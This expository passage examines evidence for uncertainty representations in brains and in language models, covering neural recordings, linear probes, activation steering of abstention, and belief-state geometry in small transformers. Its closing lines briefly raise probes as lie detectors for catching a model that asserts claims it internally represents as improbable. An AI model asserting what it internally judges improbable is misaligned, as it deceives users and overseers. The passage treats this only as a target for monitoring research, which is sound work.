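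For the same reason, the spread of activity across neurons can be a poor measure of uncertainty. The faint and clear gratings in the earlier table produced equally broad patterns of activity, but the posterior for the clear grating was half as wide. Gross notes that in the 2015 experiment, the decoded uncertainty predicted how variable people's answers were, but the width of the estimated neural response did not. This is evidence against a version of Block's account in which competition increases as activity spreads over more tilts, though it is not decisive because fMRI measures the width of neural responses only roughly.

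Block could measure competition by the difference in spikes between the strongest neurons and their rivals. The neurons that prefer 20 and 40 degrees fire 24 and 8 spikes for the clear grating, a difference of 16, and 6 and 2 spikes for the faint grating, a difference of 4. This measure would follow precision much better, but it would bring back Gross's dilemma, because it is close to the differences in log probability that the population code uses. The recordings so far do not rule out a competition account that makes different predictions, because nobody has specified one in enough detail to test.

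### Stimulating and silencing neurons

Researchers have also changed the activity of some of the relevant areas directly, but mostly to study what an animal decides about motion.

M. James Nichols and William Newsome electrically stimulated neurons in MT while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. When the stimulated neurons' preferred direction and the dots' direction differed by less than about 140 degrees, the monkeys reported something like an average of the two. When the difference was larger, they reported only one of the two directions. Block takes this as a sign of competition. But a Bayesian system might also average two signals that it treated as having the same cause, so the experiment does not show which account is right.

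In 2014, Christopher Fetsch and colleagues stimulated motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys that were judging the direction of motion on a screen. The monkeys could take a small, certain reward instead of risking an answer. The stimulation changed both their choices and their willingness to take the certain reward, largely as if the motion itself had changed. This links the neurons to confidence as well as choice, but it does not isolate a signal of uncertainty, because stronger evidence for one direction should affect both.

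Recordings alone don't show that the brain uses a signal, because a neural signal can closely match the accumulated evidence without being necessary for the decision. LIP neurons seem to follow the evidence when monkeys judge motion, but in 2016 Leor Katz and colleagues temporarily silenced LIP and found almost no effect on these judgments. Silencing MT impaired them. Other areas may have made up for the loss of LIP, and the task with four shapes may depend on LIP more.

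### Which conditions have the best support

Of the proposed conditions, structural resemblance has the best support. Firing in LIP matches differences in log odds, which is much more specific than rising with certainty. In visual cortex, the evidence is mostly about order, in that higher decoded uncertainty goes with more variable answers and stronger biases. Shea holds that resemblance counts only when a system exploits it. If so, even the LIP result is incomplete without evidence that the brain uses the resemblance.

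There is moderately strong evidence that the brain uses uncertainty signals in visual cortex, because decoded uncertainty predicts behaviour even when the stimulus stays the same. Supporting results from the stimulation experiment described earlier, which changes only the uncertainty signal, would make the evidence much stronger. The experiments have not shown that the signal's only function is to represent uncertainty. They have ruled out simple effects of the contrast on the screen, but the signal could still reflect the observer's own estimate of that contrast.

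Researchers have done the least to test whether the brain uses this activity as a probability. In these experiments, they recorded while people or monkeys did a task they already knew, so a well-chosen rule of thumb could explain the behaviour. A better experiment would use activity recorded in one task to predict choices in another with unfamiliar rewards. For example, after decoding a monkey's uncertainty while it sorted gratings into two classes, researchers could triple the reward for one class. The decoded uncertainty on each trial should then predict how far the monkey moves its boundary between the classes, before it has had time to learn a new one.

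## Reading uncertainty from the activations of trained models

Experimenters cannot yet change a brain's signal for uncertainty without changing anything else. This is easier in artificial networks, because researchers can record every unit and alter any of them while keeping the input the same. Much of this work concerns language models. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called activations. These play the role that firing rates play in the brain. A series of layers transforms the activations, and the last layer assigns a probability to every possible next token.

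### How researchers train a probe

To look for information about whether a model's answers are right, researchers put thousands of questions to it, record the activations at a fixed point, such as the last token of the question, and mark each answer right or wrong. They then fit a probe. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard formula:

p(right) = σ(w·h + b)

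Here h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The function σ maps the total, w·h + b, to a number between 0 and 1, so a total of 0.85 gives 0.70. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model.

Such probes can work very well. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) describes one trained on 2,000 arithmetic problems, of which the model answered 1,600 correctly. Its AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This means the probe gives a randomly chosen problem the model gets right a higher score than a randomly chosen problem it gets wrong 93 percent of the time.

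Other probes predict how varied the model's answers would be. To measure this, researchers ask the model the same question several times, for example ten, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and group answers that have the same meaning. The entropy of the groups is 0 bits if all ten answers agree, 0.72 bits if they split eight to two, and 1 bit if they split evenly between two groups. A probe can learn to predict this number from the model's activations as it reads the question once, which saves generating ten answers. Low entropy doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that has learned a popular misconception may give the same wrong answer every time.

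### What a successful probe shows

As with brain recordings, a probe's success shows that information is available, but not that the system uses it, or even that training put it there.

A probe that predicts a model's errors from its activations may only be picking up information from the text. Questions about obscure people tend to be harder, so activations that mark a name as rare would help to predict errors even if no later layer treated rarity as a reason for doubt. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tests for this on 7,227 trivia questions by training a separate predictor on the words and lengths of the questions and answers. A probe that does no better than this predictor provides no information beyond what is already in the text.

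An untrained network is another useful comparison. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small networks on sequences produced by a process with four hidden states. When the sequences gave clear evidence about the hidden state, a linear probe accounted for 92.5 percent of the variation in the correct posterior (R² = 0.925). But the average error (0 is perfect) was 0.029 for the trained networks, 0.032 for identical untrained networks, and 0.027 for a probe that saw only the last four tokens. This is another case of the readout fallacy, because the probe could do most of the inference itself.

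### Output probability, stated confidence and internal state

A language model's "confidence" can mean the probability it assigns to the next token, a number or phrase it writes when asked how sure it is, or some state in its activations.

A language model's output probabilities are for the next token, so they can differ from its confidence in a claim. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give 0.6 to "Canberra" and 0.3 to "The", as the start of "The capital is Canberra". Its probability of giving the right answer is then higher than 0.6. When a model is asked to simulate a coin toss, a probability of 0.5 for "heads" need not reflect any missing knowledge. The last step of the computation rescales the token probabilities to sum to 1, so their coherence is not evidence that the model's probabilities for claims are coherent.

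Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared all three. They gave four models 1,000 general-knowledge questions with four options each, and rescaled the output probabilities to match the models' accuracy on other questions. To get stated confidence, they showed each model its own answer and had it choose one of ten levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Stated confidence and the rescaled probabilities correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4.

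In one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, linear probes on the activations just before the answer accounted for 58 percent of the variation in output confidence and 39 percent of the variation in stated confidence. Much of the variation the probes captured in each measure was not shared with the other. Kumaran and colleagues infer that both measures are partial readouts of a richer internal representation of confidence. This is possible, but two unrelated signals at the same place in the network would give the same result.

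The same activations poorly predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the output probability. So, contrary to a popular idea, a model's activations don't always contain much more information about its errors than its outputs do, although they do in some cases. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) probed models with 7 to 70 billion parameters after they had read a question but before they began to answer. The probes were better than the models' stated confidence at predicting whether the models would succeed.

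### Networks trained on a known hidden process

Nobody knows the correct posterior for most questions about the real world. Researchers therefore also train networks on sequences from a process whose rules they chose, so they can calculate what an ideal observer would infer.

Suppose a hidden switch stays in position A or position B. In A, the process produces a 1 with probability 0.8, and in B with probability 0.3. Both positions are equally likely at first. If the first symbol is a 1, the posterior probability of A is:

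(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.73

The probability that the next symbol is also a 1 is 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.3, or about 0.66. A network trained to predict symbols should therefore output 0.66. If the network also contains a state for the posterior, that state should encode 0.73, which does not appear in the output.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such states in transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. The main process they used to generate training sequences had three hidden states, and the state could change after every symbol. A posterior over three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. They fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activations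 to the three probabilities, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

A map fitted to 20 percent of the data still produced the pattern on the rest. Shuffling the posteriors among the sequences made the mapped points collapse to the centre of the triangle. The fit also improved gradually during training, so the network's initial wiring can't explain all of it.

A second process tested whether the activations held more than the next prediction. A simpler process from the same paper, which repeats a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit, illustrates the idea. The observer starts without knowing the position in the cycle, so the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true after the observer has seen a 1 and then a 0. But the probability that the next two digits are both 0 has fallen from 1/6 to zero, so the two posteriors over the position differ although they give the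 same next prediction.

The process in the actual test had 36 posteriors, many of which shared a next prediction. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the posteriors, with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next predictions. The researchers had to combine activations from all the layers to find this match.

This is strong evidence of structural resemblance, because the activations preserve more than the order of the posteriors. A posterior halfway between two others corresponds to activations halfway between theirs in the relevant dimensions. It is weaker evidence that the network uses the state that the probe reads. A network that predicts nearly perfectly has to respond to whatever distinguishes one posterior from another, but a transformer has access to every earlier symbol, so it could compute each prediction from scratch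 without relying on that state.

When a transformer processes a token, it takes a weighted average of information from that token and earlier ones. These attention weights are never negative and always sum to 1, so they have the form of a probability distribution. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) compares this averaging with averaging over a posterior, but points out that the resemblance does not automatically make the weights posterior probabilities.

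### Larger and more natural cases

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five hidden processes into a single stream of symbols. A joint posterior over the five would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate posteriors need only 10. During training, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95 percent of the variation in the activations fell to about 10. This is closer to the minimality Kalburge and Lengyel require than anything they found in their own networks, though the remaining 5 percent could still carry other information about the input. When the processes were not independent, the networks still began with separate posteriors, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate.

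*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how the posterior changes from one symbol to the next and describes an algorithm that carries out a constrained version of this update through attention.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.2-1B, an ordinary language model rather than a purpose-built network. They gave it long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, its probabilities for the next number resembled that bell curve. The activations for different means lay along a smooth, curved path. When the researchers moved the activations in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700, the mean of the predictions shifted, but their spread also grew. Moving the activations along the curved path largely avoided the increase in spread.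 So even with full access to the network, an experimenter who wants to change one part of a distribution without changing another has to find the right path.

It is unclear whether these states are posteriors over the mean and the spread, as Sarfati and colleagues describe them. If the numbers have a standard deviation of 100, an observer who has seen 100 of them should be uncertain about the mean by only about 10. A state that encodes the standard deviation represents how variable the numbers are. To represent the observer's uncertainty about the mean, a state would have to encode the 10.

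### Changing a posterior inside a small network

Abdullah X's networks show why intervention matters. The probe worked almost as well on an untrained network, but changing the trained networks' activations affected their predictions. When the hidden state was easy to infer, replacing the activations with the average for a chosen state moved the output towards the prediction for that state, and using the average for a wrong state moved it away. This selective effect disappeared when the sequences gave little evidence about the hidden state.

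Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, ran a more demanding test on 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each. Every sequence contained symbols for a hidden cause and its two effects, in random order. Suppose each effect matches the cause 80 percent of the time, and the network has seen one positive effect. The cause is then positive with probability 0.8, and the other effect is positive with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If an experimenter raises the network's internal probability of a positive cause to 0.95, its probability that the other effect is positive should rise to 0.77.

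One direction in the network's activations indicated which value of the cause the evidence favoured. Pushing the activations along this direction changed the predictions for both the cause and the unseen effect, roughly as Bayes' rule requires. A signal that only made the network more decisive would not be expected to link the two predictions by the right amount. The training data also fixed the generative model in advance, which greatly reduces the problem of model indeterminacy.

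The direction carried only part of the posterior, namely whether the evidence was positive, negative or balanced. A later step that rescales the activations gave the same evidence more influence when the network had seen two effects instead of one. The networks also made the right kind of inference in cases the researchers had withheld from training, but they gave two agreeing effects too little weight there. These results are the best evidence so far that an artificial network uses an internal state as a probability, but the networks and their task are extremely simple.

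### Harding's criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

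Harding draws partly on Shea's theory and turns each criterion into a test. A probe tests for information. To test for use, researchers remove the information that probes can read, leave the activations otherwise unchanged, and check whether performance gets worse. To test for misrepresentation, they alter the activations so that later layers treat the input as if it had a different property. This change should usually make performance worse, and correcting a representation that was already wrong should improve it.

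*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that a general account of representation should not depend on a particular task. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion because representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. This reason seems right, since a model can fail even when its state is accurate. But the criterion is still useful for uncertainty, because a state that signals too much certainty would help explain why a model answers too often.

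A study of flight recommendations shows how a model can meet the first criterion and fail the second. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines two versions of the language model Gemma-2 9B. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. From these choices it could infer how much the user cared about price, duration, number of stops and departure time. One version had been trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and the other on the users' true choices.

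| | Trained on the Bayesian assistant | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that match the assistant's | 84% | 69% |
| Error of the posterior a probe recovers (0 is perfect) | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Correct response to an altered posterior (chance is about 50%) | 77% | 52% |
| Match with the assistant when a separate program uses the decoded posterior | 86% | 78% |

For the third row, the researchers moved the activations halfway towards those typical of a particular preference, such as a strong dislike of high prices. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

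Probes could recover much of the posterior from both versions, but only the version trained on the assistant's recommendations clearly relied on it. A separate program using the other version's decoded posterior did better than that version itself, so the model had left some of the information unused. Even in the version trained on recommendations, the posterior remained readable in the upper layers, where changing it no longer affected the recommendations. The researchers also had to change 33 tokens across eight layers to get an effect, so they had not isolated a compact state.

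### Steering confidence and watching for abstention

Kumaran and colleagues altered the confidence of Gemma 3 27B by changing its activations. They gave the model questions with four possible answers and told it to abstain, by choosing a fifth option, if none was clearly correct. They then selected 25 correctly answered questions on which the model strongly favoured an answer over abstaining, and 25 on which it barely did. They computed the difference between the two groups' average activations and added it to or subtracted it from the activations on 500 other questions. Without any change, the model abstained on 28.2 percent of these questions. It abstained on 66.5 percent with the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0 percent with the strongest push towards high confidence.

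This shows that the direction controls abstention, but it may not represent confidence. The researchers chose the questions by comparing the output probability of the best answer with that of the fifth option, abstaining, so the direction may just raise or lower the probability of that option. They attribute 67 percent of the effect to a shift in output probability from abstaining to answering. This doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, because the model always picked the most probable option, so the shift is nearly the same thing as the change in behaviour they want to explain. A better test would apply the same direction in a task with no fifth option and check whether the model hedged its statements or made smaller bets.

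In another part of the study, the researchers told models to abstain when their confidence fell below a given percentage. If a model treated its rescaled output probability as its chance of being right, then at a probability of 80 percent it should start abstaining when the threshold reached 80 percent. GPT-4o's switching point was about 46 percent. Each extra point of confidence moved the switching point by 1.8 points, compared with about 1 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. GPT-4o's behaviour clearly depended on something related to confidence, but it did not treat the measured probability as its chance of being right. It might have acted consistently on a different number, in which case that number should also predict its choices in other tasks.

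*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) suggests a way to predict the effect of a push of a given size. It treats steering as multiplying the odds of a hypothesis by the same factor whatever the input, much like a change in the prior. In the example of the hidden switch, a push that raised the prior odds of A from 1:1 to 3:1 should raise the posterior after a 1 from 0.73 to 0.89. If the results matched such predictions at many strengths of evidence, that would be more informative than a rise in abstention. But a constant added to the final output could produce the same pattern, so researchers would also need to check linked predictions, as Mohammadpour and Franke did.

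A state may represent probabilities even if changing it leaves the output unchanged. If two hypotheses make the same prediction about the next token, moving probability from one to the other should not affect that prediction. Researchers therefore have to test a state on questions where the hypotheses make different predictions.

### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, start from formal epistemology. They note that the usual ways of measuring credences don't work for language models, which cannot collect their winnings and may not want them. On the other hand, researchers can inspect a model's internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling such a state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

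- **Accuracy:** the decoded beliefs are mostly true, or score well as probabilities, on subjects where the model should do well.
- **Coherence:** they roughly obey logic and probability theory, and do not change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

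One thought experiment tests whether a model uses a representation by altering how the model represents the claim that umbrellas keep people dry. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, the original representation probably functioned as a belief.

Suppose a probe gives 0.7 to the claim that a river flows north and 0.5 to the claim that it does not. The numbers sum to 1.2, so anyone who bet at these prices would be open to a Dutch book. Another pair of numbers would also be more accurate whether or not the river flows north. In the table, inaccuracy is the sum of the squared distances between each number and its claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

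| Claim and negation | Penalty if the river flows north | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The coherent pair does better whichever way the river flows. As with people, one such failure doesn't show that the model lacks a belief. The fault may also lie in the probe: if it picks up how familiar a sentence sounds as well as how likely it is, it may score both sentences too high.

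Earlier probes had a similar problem. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even after training on some other negations.

If a probe reads 0.7 for a claim and 0.5 for its negation, averaging 0.7 with 1 − 0.5 gives 0.6, but this only hides the incoherence, as rescaling does with neural signals. The model's behaviour is a better guide. If someone tells the model to assert the claim only when it is more than 65 percent sure, it should assert the claim if it acts on 0.7 but not if it acts on 0.6. If neither number predicts what the model does over many such choices, the probe has not found the model's probability.

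### Do probes work on new subjects?

The evidence on uniformity is mixed. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 questions to find the average difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers, then scored new answers by how far their activations lay in that direction. The score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the output probability. They have since retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so the size of this advantage deserves some caution.

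The researchers also compared the directions they found for science questions, high-school biology questions and questions that invite common misconceptions. In two small models, these directions were nearly at right angles. A direction from the science questions helped with related school subjects but not with the misconceptions. This seems to count against a single internal measure of being right, but an average over 50 questions also picks up whatever else is peculiar to those questions, which could hide a weaker direction that all the subjects share.

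Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had more success with probes trained on trivia. These predicted whether models would be right on several other sets of factual questions, and their scores were also closely related to whether a model answered "I don't know". However, they predicted whether the model was about to succeed, which is different from whether a given answer is true. According to *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), this approach worked less well for mathematical reasoning. The AUC of 0.93 for arithmetic came from a probe trained on arithmetic, so the signal may differ between subjects.

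A change of subject is also an easier test for a probe than a change in the cause of uncertainty. A model may be unsure because it lacks a fact, because the question is ambiguous, or because a calculation is long. A test of source invariance would compare a missing fact with a long calculation that the model is equally likely to get wrong, and check whether the state is the same in both cases. A probe trained on trivia doesn't show source invariance by succeeding on more trivia.

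### The model's own probability, or a useful warning

Before anyone calls a probe's output the model's own probability, the probe should do better than predictors that see only the text, and better than the same probe on an untrained network. It should keep working when the subject and the cause of uncertainty change, and its outputs should be roughly coherent across negations, combinations and rewordings. Changing the state should then change the model's behavior in the direction and by the amount that probability theory predicts, including in a task that wasn't used to find the state. If the probe reads 0.8 from a state but the model acts as if its chance of being right were 0.5, the 0.8 shouldn't be treated as the model's probability.

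None of the confidence probes described here for general-purpose language models has passed all these tests. The tiny transformers and the flight model come closest, and in both cases the researchers knew the correct posterior and the task was narrow.

A probe can give useful warnings of errors even if it doesn't read a probability. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong, and a probe flags 250 answers, of which 150 are wrong. Someone who checks the flagged answers will find errors twice as often as someone who checks answers at random, and the error rate among the unflagged answers is 20 percent, compared with 30 percent overall. The probe is equally useful for this purpose if it only detects how rare a name is. But it has to work on the questions people actually ask, and do better than the output probability, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain.

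The difference matters again when the questions change. A probe that relies on rare names will raise false alarms about an obscure subject the model has learned well, and will miss errors about famous people. It would also be poor at lie detection, one of the uses Herrmann and Levinstein have in mind. To catch a model asserting something it represents as improbable, a probe has to read the probability the model assigns to the claim rather than the difficulty of the question.
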